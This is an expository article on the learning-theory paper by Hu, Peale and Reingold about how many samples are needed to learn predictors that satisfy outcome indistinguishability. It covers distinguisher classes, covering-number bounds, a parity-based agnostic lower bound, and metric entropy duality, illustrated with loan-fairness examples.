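# The Sample Complexity of Outcome Indistinguishability and Metric Entropy Duality (Hu, Peale and Reingold)

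## What outcome indistinguishability asks of a predictor

Outcome indistinguishability (OI) is a standard for judging algorithms that predict probabilities, such as the chance that a borrower will repay a loan or that a patient will survive five years. Nobody can check such a probability directly, since each borrower repays or defaults only once. OI instead uses the predictions to simulate an outcome for each individual, by tossing a coin weighted by the predicted probability. The predictor meets the standard if no test in a chosen set can distinguish the simulated outcomes from the real ones.

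The sample complexity of the task is the number of real outcomes a learner needs to produce such a predictor. *Metric Entropy Duality and the Sample Complexity of Outcome Indistinguishability* (Hu, Peale and Reingold, 2022) gave the first characterizations of it. The paper builds on two earlier ones that Omer Reingold co-wrote. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) introduced multicalibration, a fairness requirement on predictions for many overlapping groups at once. *Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2020) then proposed OI as a more general framework.

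### Predictors, tests and advantage

Let X be a set of individuals and μ a distribution over them. A predictor is a function p that gives each individual x a probability p(x) of a yes outcome, written o = 1. The target predictor p*, which the learner does not know, generates the real outcomes. The definition applies whether or not the world is really random, so the values of p* may all be 0 or 1.

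A distinguisher, or test, takes an individual paired with an outcome and either accepts or rejects the pair, perhaps with some randomness of its own. The distinguishing advantage of a test d is the gap between its two acceptance rates:

adv_d(p, p*) = | Pr[d accepts (x, o), with o from p] − Pr[d accepts (x, o), with o from p*] |

In both terms, x comes from μ. The advantage of a distinguisher class D is the largest advantage of any test in it (strictly, the supremum), and p satisfies OI with tolerance ε if the advantage of D is at most ε.

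Dwork and colleagues defined four levels of OI, which they illustrate with a medical board auditing a program that predicts five-year survival. At the first level, "no-access", the board gets only patients' files and outcomes. At the second, it also gets the program's prediction for each of those patients. At the third, it may query the program on any patient, and at the fourth, it may read the code. Hu and colleagues treat only no-access OI, where a test takes only one individual and one outcome as input.

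Denying a test access to the prediction limits what it can detect. Suppose that every individual has a true probability of 1/2, and that a predictor assigns 0 or 1 to each of them haphazardly. Dwork and colleagues point out that such a predictor is still right on average over every reasonably simple group, so simple no-access tests will not detect it. A test with access to the prediction can detect it by accepting when the outcome matches the prediction. Simulated outcomes always match and real ones match half the time, so the test has an advantage of 1/2.

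### The loan example

Hu and colleagues begin with the example of a lender. A minority makes up 10% of the applicants, and 40% of its members would repay a loan. The lender's classifier classifies 99% of the majority correctly and rejects everyone in the minority. Its overall error is only about 5% (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.049), but it misclassifies 40% of the minority, all of them people who would have repaid.

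Suppose a test accepts a pair when the individual belongs to the minority and repaid. On real outcomes it accepts with probability 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04. The classifier is equivalent to a predictor with p(x) = 0 for everyone in the minority, so the test never accepts on simulated outcomes. The test's advantage is therefore 0.04, and the classifier fails at any tolerance below that. It would pass at ε = 0.05, so the tolerance matters as much as the choice of tests. Dwork and colleagues calculate the error in a group's average prediction by dividing the advantage by the group's share of the population, which here gives 0.04 ÷ 0.1 = 0.4. Keeping that error to 0.05 requires a tolerance of 0.005, and smaller groups need proportionally smaller tolerances.

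Passing this one test is not enough, though. The test has no advantage against a predictor that gives every minority applicant the same 0.4, and Hébert-Johnson and colleagues had already warned that such a blanket average hurts the qualified members of a group. Suppose the lender can use its data to identify a quarter of the minority applicants of whom 85% repay, against 25% of the other minority applicants. A test that accepts only members of that quarter who repaid will accept real pairs with probability 0.025 × 0.85, about 0.021, and simulated pairs with probability 0.025 × 0.4 = 0.010. If D includes this test, the flat prediction fails at ε = 0.01.

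### Tests as functions

Only one feature of a test affects its advantage: how far its chance of accepting x moves when the outcome changes from 0 to 1. Write

f_d(x) = Pr[d accepts (x, 1)] − Pr[d accepts (x, 0)],

a number between −1 and 1. If the outcome comes from p, the test accepts x with probability Pr[d accepts (x, 0)] + p(x) f_d(x). The first term is the same for p and for p*, so it cancels in the difference, and what remains is

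adv_d(p, p*) = | E[ f_d(x) (p(x) − p*(x)) ] |.

For the loan test, f_d is 1 on the minority and 0 elsewhere. A test that accepts minority applicants regardless of the outcome has f_d = 0 everywhere and can detect nothing. Conversely, every function f with values between −1 and 1 comes from some test. Where f(x) is positive, the test accepts (x, 1) with probability f(x) and rejects (x, 0). Where f(x) is negative, it accepts (x, 0) with probability −f(x) and rejects (x, 1). Hu and colleagues therefore treat D as a set of functions on X instead of a set of tests. Predictors are also functions on X, so the two classes are in the same space, and most of what the paper proves depends on this.

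The formula shows that no-access OI is a requirement already in the fairness literature. Kim, Ghorbani and Zou (2018), in *Multiaccuracy*, call a predictor multiaccurate if its errors, weighted by any function c from a chosen class with values in [−1, 1], average to at most α. No-access OI bounds the absolute value of the same quantity, and adding the negative of each function to the class removes this difference. The equivalence also indicates how strong no-access OI is. Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues (2025), in *How Global Calibration Strengthens Multiaccuracy*, place multiaccuracy on "the lowest rung" of three such standards because it is efficient and easy to achieve but rather weak alone. Multicalibration, which also requires correct averages among individuals who received the same prediction, is the strongest of the three and needs more samples. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration*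 (2026) has since shown that it can take more samples than calibrating over the whole population.

The definition also relates OI to accuracy, measured by the predictor's ℓ1 error E|p(x) − p*(x)|, the average absolute difference between predicted and target probabilities. No test's advantage can exceed the ℓ1 error, because f_d takes values between −1 and 1. If D contains every function with values ±1, the largest advantage equals the ℓ1 error. The function that is 1 where p(x) ≥ p*(x) and −1 elsewhere attains it, because its product with p(x) − p*(x) is |p(x) − p*(x)| at every point. Constructing this test requires knowing p*, but D contains it anyway. Learning a predictor with low ℓ1 error is therefore the same as achieving OI with the largest possible D.

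With a smaller D, the advantage can be far below the ℓ1 error. Dwork and colleagues imagine a population in which half the individuals have target probability 1 and half have 0, with no efficient way to tell the halves apart. A predictor that assigns 1/2 to everyone has an ℓ1 error of 1/2, but no efficient test has a noticeable advantage against it.

### A looser standard for scarce data

Researchers introduced OI and multicalibration as demands that went beyond accuracy. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues noted that a predictor close enough to p* in ℓ1 error would be multicalibrated anyway, but that p* is usually too complex to learn that well. A predictor that meets an ℓ1 target also always meets OI at the same tolerance, so OI is stricter only when its tolerance is smaller. For example, if each applicant either would or would not repay, the loan classifier's ℓ1 error is its error rate, 0.049,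 which meets an accuracy target of 0.05, yet the classifier fails OI at a tolerance of 0.03.

Hu and colleagues adopt this second reading, treating OI as a relaxation that is useful when there are too few data for a low ℓ1 error. Their example is a self-driving car whose model must decide whether an image of the road contains an obstruction. With limited data, the error may not fall below 1%. Missing a parked vehicle is far more serious than missing leaves, and since serious obstructions may occur in fewer than 1% of images, a 1% error could include missing all of them. If D includes the test that accepts when the image contains a large obstruction and the outcome is 1, a predictor that badly underestimates the probability of an obstruction in those images will have a high advantage. They also suggest filling D with all tests that small circuits can compute, reasoning that large obstructions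 are easier to recognise than twigs and plastic bags. With a well-chosen D, they argue, one may prefer a predictor with ℓ1 error 0.2 and advantage 0.01 to one with 0.1 on both.

The argument is sound as far as it goes, but it depends on the tests. Someone must either be able to name the errors that matter or trust that simple tests will cover them. The tolerance ε must also be smaller for rarer events. If large obstructions appear in 0.5% of images, a predictor that misses all of them has an advantage of only 0.005 on the test above, so it passes at ε = 0.01. Keeping the average shortfall on those images to 0.1 requires ε = 0.0005. A smaller ε generally requires more samples, which offsets some of the reduction from a small D.

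### Measuring the size of a class

To say how much a given D saves, one needs a measure of how large a class of functions is from the standpoint of another. Define the inner product of two functions as ⟨f, g⟩ = E[f(x) g(x)], with x from μ. A class F then induces a norm on functions,

‖g‖_F = the largest value of |⟨f, g⟩| over all f in F,

which Hu and colleagues call the dual Minkowski norm. (It is technically a semi-norm, since a function other than zero can have norm zero.) In this notation the advantage of D is simply a distance between predictors, ‖p − p*‖_D. Nothing prevents the classes from trading places. For two tests, ‖d₁ − d₂‖_P is small when no predictor in the class P gives them noticeably different averages.

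The covering number N_D(P, ε) is the fewest members of P such that every member of P lies within ε of one of them in the norm that D induces. The metric entropy is its base-2 logarithm. Suppose that P contains all predictors and D contains only the loan test. The test's result depends on the predictor only through E[p(x)] restricted to the minority, a number between 0 and 0.1. Five predictors, with values 0.01, 0.03, 0.05, 0.07 and 0.09, cover that range at ε = 0.01, so the metric entropy is at most log 5, about 2.3. If D instead contains all tests, the norm is the ℓ1 error, and the metric entropy over m equally likely individuals is at least m/8 even at the coarser scale ε = 1/6.

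It remains to say what the learner knows and what counts as success. The learner receives n examples (x, o), drawn independently with x from μ and o from p*, and must output a predictor that meets its target with probability at least 1 − δ. The sample complexity is the smallest n for which some algorithm manages this. Computing time does not count, and the output need not belong to P. Two choices then give four settings:

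- In the distribution-specific setting the learner knows μ. In the distribution-free setting it does not, and one algorithm must succeed on every μ.
- In the realizable setting p* lies in P, and the target is an advantage of at most ε. In the agnostic setting p* may be anything, and the learner's advantage may exceed that of the best predictor in P by at most ε.

If P contains all predictors, the realizable and agnostic settings coincide, since the best member of P is then p* itself.

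### Why neither class settles the count alone

In older branches of learning theory, a single class determines the sample complexity, up to factors in ε and δ. For example, the fat-shattering dimension of P determines it for predictors judged by ℓ1 error on unknown distributions. Hu and colleagues use a short example to show that one number for P and another for D cannot determine the sample complexity of OI.

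Suppose the population is split into two equal halves, X₁ and X₂. Let P contain every predictor that is 0 on all of X₁, with no restriction on X₂. Let D₁ contain every test that rejects all pairs from X₁, so that its tests can accept only pairs from X₂, and let D₂ contain every test that rejects all pairs from X₂. The two distinguisher classes are the same except that the halves are swapped, so any complexity measure that depends only on the distinguisher class must have the same value for both.

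Against D₁, the predictor to be learned can be arbitrary on X₂, and D₁ contains every possible test there, so the task is equivalent to learning to ℓ1 error ε on that half. The number of examples needed grows with the number of individuals in X₂. Against D₂, the learner needs no examples. Its tests depend only on individuals in X₁, where every predictor in P is 0, so any member of P has advantage exactly zero.

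The covering number reflects this difference because it depends on both P and the tests, which define the norm. Under the norm from D₂, all of P collapses to a single point, with metric entropy 0, while under the norm from D₁ the metric entropy grows in proportion to the size of X₂. We can also cover the tests under the norm that P induces. Every test in D₂ has inner product zero with every predictor in P, so D₂ collapses to a point as well. The two metric entropies are trivially equal here, but Hu and colleagues proved that they stay close in general, up to factors that depend on ε.

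## Learning from samples when the population is known

A learner that knows μ can compute the average of any function over the population, so it can compute the distance between two predictors in the norm defined by D before seeing any data. Only the outcomes are unknown. Suppose for now that the target p* is in P (the realizable setting).

### Fitting the observed outcomes

The obvious procedure is empirical risk minimization, which means choosing the candidate that fits the data best. Since P may be infinite, the learner first replaces it with P′, a smallest subset that covers P at scale ε/2 in the norm from D. It then returns the p in P′ with the smallest value of

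loss(p) = max over d in D of | (1/n) Σ d(xᵢ)(p(xᵢ) − oᵢ) |,

which is the advantage of D as it appears on the n examples. Gyora Benedek and Alon Itai proved in 1991 that this works when D contains all tests and every predictor is binary, with values 0 and 1 only. The number of samples then grows with the logarithm of the size of P′. Hu and colleagues show that the procedure can fail if either condition is missing.

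Their first example keeps all the tests. P contains three constant predictors, which give everyone 0, 1/2 or 1. The target is 1/2, and ε is 1/3. Any two of the three are at least 1/2 apart, so P′ must contain all of them, and only the predictor 1/2 is an acceptable answer. If no individual occurs twice in the sample, D contains a test whose sign matches p(xᵢ) − oᵢ at every example, so loss(p) is the average of |p(xᵢ) − oᵢ|. The predictor 1/2 therefore always has a loss of 1/2. The loss of the predictor 0 is the fraction of 1s in the sample, and the loss of the predictor 1 is the fraction of 0s. Unless exactly half the outcomes are 1, one of these fractions is below 1/2 and the procedure returns 0 or 1. At n = 100 an exact half has a probability of about 8%, so the procedure fails at least 92% of the time. It fails more often with more data, because the probability of an exact half falls to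 0.8% at n = 10,000.

The example needs a population so large that a sample almost never contains the same individual twice, a condition that Hu and colleagues leave out of their lemma. A test has only one value at each individual, so if someone occurs twice, once with each outcome, the two errors of the predictor 1/2 have opposite signs and cancel, while the errors of the predictors 0 and 1 never cancel. With a population of one, the loss of a constant b is the distance from b to the fraction of 1s, and the procedure returns 1/2 almost every time.

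With a large population, empirical risk minimization does fail, even though the problem is easy. A learner could return 1/2 whenever it has seen both outcomes, and otherwise return the one outcome it has seen. When the target is 1/2, this rule fails only if all n outcomes agree, which has probability 1/32 for six examples. Empirical risk minimization does badly because D contains a test that follows the coin tosses in the sample.

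The second example has only binary predictors but a restricted D. Three special individuals share half the probability, and m ordinary ones share the other half. A test may take any values on the special individuals and on any n of the ordinary ones, but must be 0 on the rest. One predictor in P is 0 everywhere, and another is 1 on exactly the ordinary individuals. If m is much larger than n, every test detects only a tiny part of the difference between them, so the cover contains only one of the two. Suppose it contains the second and the target is the first. The sample contains at most n ordinary individuals, so some test covers all of them, and the second predictor appears wrong half the time on the sample. A third member of P is 1 on two of the special individuals and 0 on everyone else. It appears wrong only a third of the time, so the procedure returns it, although its advantage of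 1/3 exceeds the tolerance of 1/4.

### Covering the tests instead

In both examples the loss depends on a test that fits the particular sample. Hu and colleagues replace the procedure with an algorithm that they call Distinguisher Covering, which settles on a list of tests before it uses the data. It has four steps:

1. Form Q = P − P, the set of all differences p₁ − p₂ between members of P.
2. Find a smallest subset D′ of D such that every test in D lies within ε/2 of a member of D′ in the norm that Q induces. Let N be the number of tests in D′.
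3. For each test d in D′, compute K(d) = (1/n) Σ oᵢ d(xᵢ) from the sample.
4. Return a predictor p in P whose largest gap |⟨p, d⟩ − K(d)| over the tests in D′ is within ε/16 of the smallest possible.

The quantity K(d) estimates ⟨p*, d⟩, because the expected value of o·d(x) is E[p*(x) d(x)]. Since the learner knows μ, it can compute ⟨p, d⟩ exactly for each candidate p. The learner covers D in the norm from Q because it needs tests only to distinguish members of P from one another. Two tests are interchangeable for that purpose if they have the same inner product with every difference p₁ − p₂ between members of P, even if they differ as functions.

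In the earlier example with three constants, the members of Q are the constants 0, ±1/2 and ±1, so the distance between two tests is the difference between their averages over the population. Those averages range from −1 to 1. At ε = 1/3, a cover needs six tests, which can all be constant functions. For a constant test, K(d) is a multiple of the fraction of 1s in the sample, so the algorithm compares this fraction with 0, 1/2 and 1, as one would by hand.

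The algorithm needs the cover. Suppose that the learner instead took the largest gap over all of D, that D contains every test, and that P contains only the constants 0 and 1. Let the target be 1, so that every outcome is 1. For the predictor 0, the largest gap is 1. For the correct predictor, the test that is −1 on the sampled individuals and 1 on everyone else has a true average close to 1 in a large population but a sample average of −1, so the gap is nearly 2. The learner would therefore always return 0. This example, which Hu and colleagues give in a footnote, shows that replacing the loss function alone would not have fixed the older procedure.

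### How many samples suffice

For the proof, suppose that for every test d in D′ the estimate K(d) is within ε/16 of ⟨p*, d⟩. The target p* belongs to P and has a largest gap of at most ε/16, so the predictor p that the algorithm returns has a largest gap of at most ε/8. Each test in D′ then has an advantage of at most ε/8 + ε/16 = 3ε/16 against p. Any other test d in D has a neighbour d′ in D′ within ε/2. Since p − p* belongs to Q, replacing d with d′ changes the inner product with p − p* by at most ε/2. The advantage of D is therefore at most 11ε/16, which is below ε.

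It remains to make all N estimates accurate at once. Hoeffding's inequality, which the lecture notes for UCSD's *MATH 281C* prove, concerns the average of n independent values from an interval [a, b]. The probability that this average misses its expectation by τ or more is at most 2 exp(−2nτ²/(b − a)²). The values oᵢd(xᵢ) lie between −1 and 1, so b − a = 2 and the bound becomes 2 exp(−nτ²/2). The probability that at least one of N estimates misses is at most N times as large. Setting that equal to δ, with τ = ε/16, gives

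n = (512/ε²) ln(2N/δ).

This is the upper bound of Hu and colleagues, O(ε⁻²(log N + log(2/δ))), with an explicit constant. It depends on the metric entropy of D in a norm that comes from P, whereas the lower bound in the next section depends on the metric entropy of P in a norm that comes from D.

For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 543,000 samples for a cover of N = 1,000 tests and about 896,000 for a cover of 1,000,000, which is 65% more data for a thousand times as many tests. The sample size depends much more strongly on the tolerance ε. The lender in the previous section needed ε = 0.005 to keep the error in the minority's average to 0.05, and at N = 1,000 the formula then gives about 217 million samples.

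The constants come from the proof, so these figures are not practical estimates. For the three constant predictors, the formula gives about 25,000 samples at ε = 1/3 and δ = 0.05, where six are enough. Some of the excess comes from using a precision of ε/16, which leaves room for targets outside P. When the target is in P, the same argument works with a precision of 7ε/32, which requires about a twelfth of the samples. Hoeffding's inequality also adds to the excess. As UCSD's notes explain, it effectively replaces the variance of the values with the largest variance possible on the interval, so it is loose when values rarely come near the ends. For the loan test, o·d(x) is 1 with probability 0.04 and otherwise 0, so its variance is about 0.038, while the bound allows for a variance of 1.

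### When the target lies outside the class

The assumption that p* belongs to P is strong, since a lender cannot verify it. Let ε₀ be the smallest advantage (strictly, the infimum) that any member of P achieves against the target p*. Even if p* is outside P, Distinguisher Covering guarantees an advantage of at most 3ε₀ + ε with the same number of samples.

The factor of three arises because p − p* no longer belongs to Q, so the cover does not control it. The proof instead goes through p̃, the best member of P. Its gaps are at most about ε₀, and the predictor p that the algorithm returns fits the estimates at least about as well, so the two predictors differ by at most about 2ε₀ on the tests in D′. Their difference belongs to Q, so the bound extends to all of D with an extra ε/2. The distance from p̃ to the target adds another ε₀, and the remaining small errors fit within ε. For example, if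 the best predictor in P has an advantage of 0.05, the guarantee is 0.15 + ε, while agnostic OI requires 0.05 + ε.

In most of learning theory, one can close such a gap with a modest increase in sample size. *Realizable Learning is All You Need* (Hopkins, Kane and colleagues, 2021) gives a general recipe for turning a realizable learner of classifiers into an agnostic one. The agnostic learner draws some unlabelled individuals and runs the realizable learner on every labelling of them that a member of the class could produce. With high probability, the resulting list contains a classifier close to the best in the class. The agnostic learner then chooses the classifier on the list that makes the fewest errors on a fresh labelled sample. The recipe increases the number of labelled examples by a factor of roughly 1/ε², and it works whether or not the distribution is known.

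For OI, the final selection is the hard step. A modest sample is enough to compare the error rates of two classifiers. But to compare the advantages of two predictors, the learner has to know how the worst test in D behaves on the target, and if the target can be anything, there may be exponentially many tests to consider. Hu and colleagues use this difficulty to prove that agnostic OI can need arbitrarily more samples than realizable OI.

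### The parity construction

The population consists of one special point, written ⊥, and all strings of m bits. The distribution μ gives ⊥ probability 1/3 and spreads the other 2/3 evenly over the strings. P contains two predictors, p₁ and p₂, which both equal 1/2 on every string. At ⊥, p₁ equals 0 and p₂ equals 1.

The tests come from parity functions. For a set S of positions, the parity of a string is 1 if it has an odd number of 1s in those positions and 0 otherwise. The corresponding test is 1 at ⊥, 1 on strings of parity 0 and −1 on strings of parity 1. The 2^m choices of S give 2^m tests. Two different parity functions agree on exactly half the strings, so any two distinct tests have inner product zero over the strings.

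If the target is p₁ or p₂, one example at ⊥ shows which one it is. Three examples include ⊥ with probability 19/27, about 70%, so three are enough to succeed with probability at least 2/3 for any m.

Now let the target be 1/2 at ⊥ and deterministic on the strings. A parity target is 1 on strings whose parity over S is 0 and 0 on strings whose parity over S is 1, for some set S that the learner does not know. An anti-parity target swaps these two values. The table lists the largest advantage against each of three predictors, first among the parity tests and then among all possible tests.

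| Target and tests | p₁ | p₂ | 1/2 for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity target, parity tests | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| Anti-parity target, parity tests | 1/6 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Either target, all tests | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/3 |

The first row comes from the inner product of each test with the difference between target and predictor. For p₂ and a parity target, the point ⊥ contributes (1/3)(−1/2) = −1/6 to this inner product for every test. The strings contribute 1/3 for the test that matches S and nothing for the others. The total is 1/6 for the matching test and −1/6 for the rest, so the advantage is 1/6 in every case. With p₁, ⊥ contributes +1/6, and the total for the matching test is 1/2.

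The best advantage in P is thus 1/6, so a learner that matches it to within 1/8 must achieve an advantage of at most 7/24, about 0.29. It could do this by returning p₂ for a parity target and p₁ for an anti-parity target, but it cannot tell from the examples which kind of target it faces. Each example gives one linear equation, modulo 2, relating the unknown set S to whether the values are exchanged. After n examples with linearly independent strings, 2^(m−n) parity targets and equally many anti-parity targets still fit the data perfectly.

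Predicting 1/2 for everyone also fails, because its advantage is 1/3, just above the limit. To do better on a parity target, a predictor with p(⊥) ≤ 1/2 must correlate with that target on the strings, meaning that the inner product of p − 1/2 with the matching test, averaged over the strings, must be at least 1/16. The tests are orthogonal, so the squares of these inner products add up to at most 1/4, and at most 64 tests can reach 1/16. The predictor therefore works for at most 64 parity targets, though it may work for many anti-parity targets. If p(⊥) ≥ 1/2, the same holds with the two kinds exchanged. So while a million targets of each kind still fit the data, the learner succeeds little more than half the time. Hu and colleagues conclude that succeeding with probability 2/3 takes at least m − 20 samples. For strings of 1,000 bits, that is 980 samples, compared with three in the realizable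 case.

The number of samples needed grows at most linearly in m. A learner could estimate all 2^m tests from the sample and return the member of P that fits best. By the calculation with Hoeffding's inequality, a number of samples proportional to ln 2^m, and hence to m, is enough.

Distinguisher Covering avoids even this, because a single test covers D. The only nonzero members of Q are p₂ − p₁ and its negative, which vanish on the strings. All the tests are 1 at ⊥, so they all have the same inner product with p₂ − p₁, 1/3. With N = 1, the sample count is (512/ε²) ln(2/δ) for every m. But the guarantee is useless for the parity and anti-parity targets, because it allows an advantage of three times 1/6, or 1/2, and both p₁ and p₂ meet that without any data. No algorithm that had to return a member of P could improve on the factor of three with so few samples, since it could do little more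 than guess between p₁ and p₂, and the wrong one has exactly three times the advantage of the right one.

### Why more tests can make the task easier

In the realizable setting, adding tests to D can never reduce the number of samples needed, because the learner must satisfy more tests at the same tolerance. In the agnostic setting it can, as the last row of the table shows. With all tests in D, the best advantage in P against these targets rises from 1/6 to 1/2. Predicting 1/2 for everyone still gives an advantage of 1/3, which was too large before but is now below the benchmark.

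The same idea works for every target. Both members of P are 1/2 on the strings, so a learner that also predicts 1/2 there does exactly as well as they do on the strings. It only needs to estimate the rate of 1s at ⊥, which takes O(ε⁻² log(2/δ)) samples for any m. The extra tests raise the measured error of the members of P by detecting errors on the strings that the parity tests mostly missed. Agnostic sample complexity is therefore an awkward measure of how demanding a set of tests is, since a low count may only mean that the benchmark is poor. Hu and Peale (2022), in *Comparative Learning*, point to this non-monotone behaviour when they restrict their follow-up to the realizable setting.

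The gap between the two settings closes if D contains all tests and either the target or every predictor in P is binary. Empirical risk minimization over the cover of P then achieves the agnostic goal with O(ε⁻²(log N′ + log(2/δ))) samples, where N′ is the size of that cover.

A more general condition is that the target lies in the symmetric convex hull of P, which consists of all weighted averages of members of P and their negatives. The learner can then run Distinguisher Covering on the predictors in the hull instead of on P, which makes the problem realizable. Using the larger class does not raise the bound, because the hull and P induce the same norm on tests. A test's inner product with a weighted average is the weighted average of its inner products with the functions being averaged, so its absolute value cannot exceed the largest of theirs. The learner therefore reaches an advantage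 of ε even if every member of P does worse. In the parity construction, every function in the hull is constant on the strings, so the hull contains no parity or anti-parity target whose set S has at least one position.

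## The matching lower bound and metric entropy duality

The number of samples that Distinguisher Covering uses grows with the metric entropy of the tests. Finding out whether another algorithm could use far fewer requires a lower bound, a number of samples below which every algorithm fails. Hu and colleagues derive one by counting the answers an algorithm can give.

### Counting the answers

Let N be the covering number of P at scale 2ε in the norm that D induces. In the realizable setting with a known μ, an algorithm that reaches advantage ε with probability at least 1 − δ needs

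n ≥ log₂((1 − δ)N)

samples. Benedek and Itai had proved this for binary predictors and a D that contains all tests, and the general proof extends theirs.

Let S be a largest possible set of predictors from P in which every two are more than 2ε apart. Every predictor in P lies within 2ε of some member of S, since otherwise S could include it too, so S is a cover and has at least N members. Suppose the target is drawn uniformly at random from S. The algorithm's chance of success, which is at least 1 − δ, is an average over the individuals in the sample and the algorithm's own random choices, so we can fix individuals and choices for which the chance is still at least 1 − δ. Only the n yes-or-no outcomes then vary, so the algorithm has at most 2ⁿ different outputs. Each output lies within ε of at most one member of S, because the members are more than 2ε apart. The algorithm can therefore succeed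 for at most 2ⁿ of the N or more targets, which gives 1 − δ ≤ 2ⁿ/N, the required bound.

The bound is sometimes nearly exact, as an example with parity functions shows. Let the population be all strings of 12 bits, equally likely. Let P contain one predictor for each of the 4,096 parity functions, equal to 1 on strings of parity 0 and to 0 on the rest. If D contains all tests, any two of these predictors are 1/2 apart, so for ε below 1/4 a cover must include all of them. At δ = 0.05 the bound is 12 samples. Each example gives one linear equation for the unknown set of bit positions that defines the parity function, and 17 random strings include 12 linearly independent ones with probability about 97%, so 17 samples are enough.

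When outcomes are noisy, the bound can be much too low. For the loan test alone, with a P that contains all predictors, the covering number at scale 0.01 is 5, so the bound at ε = 0.005 is three samples. Meeting that tolerance requires estimating the minority's repayment rate to within 0.05, which at 95% confidence takes about 370 minority applicants, or 3,700 applicants in all. The bound is so low because the counting argument allows each outcome to provide a full bit of information, while a single repayment is very weak evidence about whether the rate is 0.40 or 0.45.

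### Exchanging the classes

This lower bound covers P, while the upper bound from Distinguisher Covering covers D. Together they give

log N_D(P, 2ε) + log(1 − δ) ≤ sample complexity ≤ O(ε⁻²(log N_P(D, ε/4) + log(2/δ))).

(Distinguisher Covering uses the norm from the differences P − P, at scale ε/2. That norm is at most twice the norm from P, so a cover at scale ε/4 in the norm from P is enough.) So far, the left side could still be much smaller than the right side.

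Hu and colleagues close the gap by dropping the middle term. Any lower bound is at most any upper bound, so the left side is at most the right side, and what remains is an inequality between two covering numbers, with no learner in it. It holds for every P and every D. Since tests are also functions on X, the two classes now differ only in their ranges, [0, 1] for predictors and [−1, 1] for tests. Replacing a function f by (1 + f)/2 turns the second range into the first and merely halves all distances. The classes can therefore swap roles, which gives Theorem 11 of the paper. Let F₁ be a class of functions with values in [−M₁, M₁] and F₂ a class with values in [−M₂, M₂]. Then for every distribution μ and every ε > 0,

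log N_{F₂}(F₁, ε) ≤ c (M₁M₂/ε)² (1 + log N_{F₁}(F₂, ε/8)),

where c is an absolute constant. The sharper of the sample counts in the previous section makes c about 1,200.

The proof derives a fact about geometry from a learning algorithm. If a few functions cover F₂, then a small sample is enough to learn any target in F₁ (rescaled to lie in [0, 1]). When the sample size n is small, the list of 2ⁿ possible outputs is short, and those outputs must come close to most members of any well-separated set in F₁. Such a set therefore cannot be large, so F₁ has a small cover.

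### Two ways to count samples

Applying Theorem 11 to each of the original bounds gives a second bound, so each class has both a lower and an upper bound. The table gives the result, Theorem 13, where O and Ω omit constant factors.

| Class to cover | No algorithm needs fewer than | Some algorithm needs at most |
|---|---|---|
| P, in the norm from D | log N_D(P, 2ε) + log(1 − δ) | O(ε⁻⁴ log N_D(P, ε/32) + ε⁻² log(2/δ)) |
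| D, in the norm from P | Ω(ε² log N_P(D, 16ε)) − 1 + log(1 − δ) | O(ε⁻² log N_P(D, ε/4) + ε⁻² log(2/δ)) |

A learner can therefore cover whichever class is easier to analyse, with a loss polynomial in 1/ε. With 1,000 tests, the metric entropy of D is at most 10 bits, no matter how rich P is or how many individuals there are. By Theorem 11, even the class of all predictors then has a metric entropy of at most a constant times 11/ε². A simpler argument would round each predictor's 1,000 inner products to a grid, but it gives a bound proportional to the number of tests rather than to the logarithm of that number. In the other direction, if P has k members, its metric entropy is at most log k for any set of tests.

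The first row also shows precisely how OI can reduce the data needed. Removing tests from D cannot raise the metric entropy of P, so the bounds for a selected set of tests are never higher than those for learning to a low ℓ1 error.

The bounds are very loose estimates of the actual sample size. In each row, the upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of ε⁻⁴, which is 10,000 at ε = 0.1 and 100 million at ε = 0.01. They also use covering numbers at scales 64 times apart, and the covering number may change a great deal between them. The theorem does establish, though, how the sample size grows with the two classes when ε is fixed.

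Part of the looseness comes from the proof, and a more direct algorithm improves the ε⁻⁴ in the first row to ε⁻². The algorithm covers P at scale ε/4 and, before seeing any data, chooses for each pair of predictors in the cover a test in D that attains or nearly attains the distance between them. It then estimates each chosen test's inner product with the target to within ε/8 and returns the member of the cover that best fits the estimates. The member nearest to the target misses each estimate by at most 3ε/8, so the returned one does too. On the test chosen for that pair, the two therefore differ by at most 3ε/4, which puts the returned predictor within ε of the target. A cover of size N has fewer than N² pairs, so O(ε⁻²(log N + log(2/δ))) samples are enough. Statisticians use the same method to choose among probability densities. Getting an upper bound from a cover of P therefore doesn't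 require duality, but the second row's lower bound does rely on it, and that bound limits how wasteful a cover of the tests can be.

### Pietsch's conjecture

Theorem 11 resembles a conjecture that Albrecht Pietsch made in 1972. It concerns classes that are convex, meaning that they contain every weighted average of their members, and symmetric, meaning that they contain the negative of each member. For two such classes over a finite X, it states that

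log N_{F₂}(F₁, ε) ≤ c₁ log N_{F₁}(F₂, ε/c₂),

with c₁ and c₂ the same for all classes, all distributions and all ε. The factor of ε⁻² is gone, but the classes must be convex and symmetric, which predictor classes and sets of tests usually are not. Neither statement implies the other.

Pietsch was studying linear operators between infinite-dimensional spaces. An operator is compact if finitely many balls of any given radius, however small, can cover the image of the unit ball. If an operator is compact, so is its adjoint, the analogue of a matrix's transpose. The conjecture would make this quantitative, since the numbers of balls needed to cover the unit-ball images of the operator and its adjoint would have comparable logarithms when the balls have comparable radii.

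Mathematicians have proved it in several cases. In 2004 Artstein, Milman and Szarek, in *Duality of Metric Entropy*, proved it when one of the two convex sets is an ellipsoid, so that one of the norms is Euclidean after a linear change of coordinates. Artstein, Milman and colleagues, in *On convexified packing and entropy duality*, extended this to a much larger family of norms, including the Lₚ norms for p strictly between 1 and infinity. Their constants depend on p and stay bounded only when p is kept away from 1 and infinity. The norm for ℓ1 error has p = 1, so this theorem gives no uniform constants when D contains all tests.

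The second of these papers also identifies what makes the general problem hard. An ordinary packing is a set of points that are far from one another. In a convexified packing, the points come in order, and each must be far from every weighted average of the points before it. For each point, a linear function then separates it from all its predecessors. If we group together the points at which their own separating functions take nearly the same value, the separating functions within each group, in reverse order, form a convexified packing for the dual problem at half the distance. Duality therefore holds for convexified packings, with a factor of only 2 between the logarithms. To prove the conjecture this way, one would still have to show that ordinary packings are never much larger than convexified ones in the same space. Artstein and colleagues knew of no counterexample to this.

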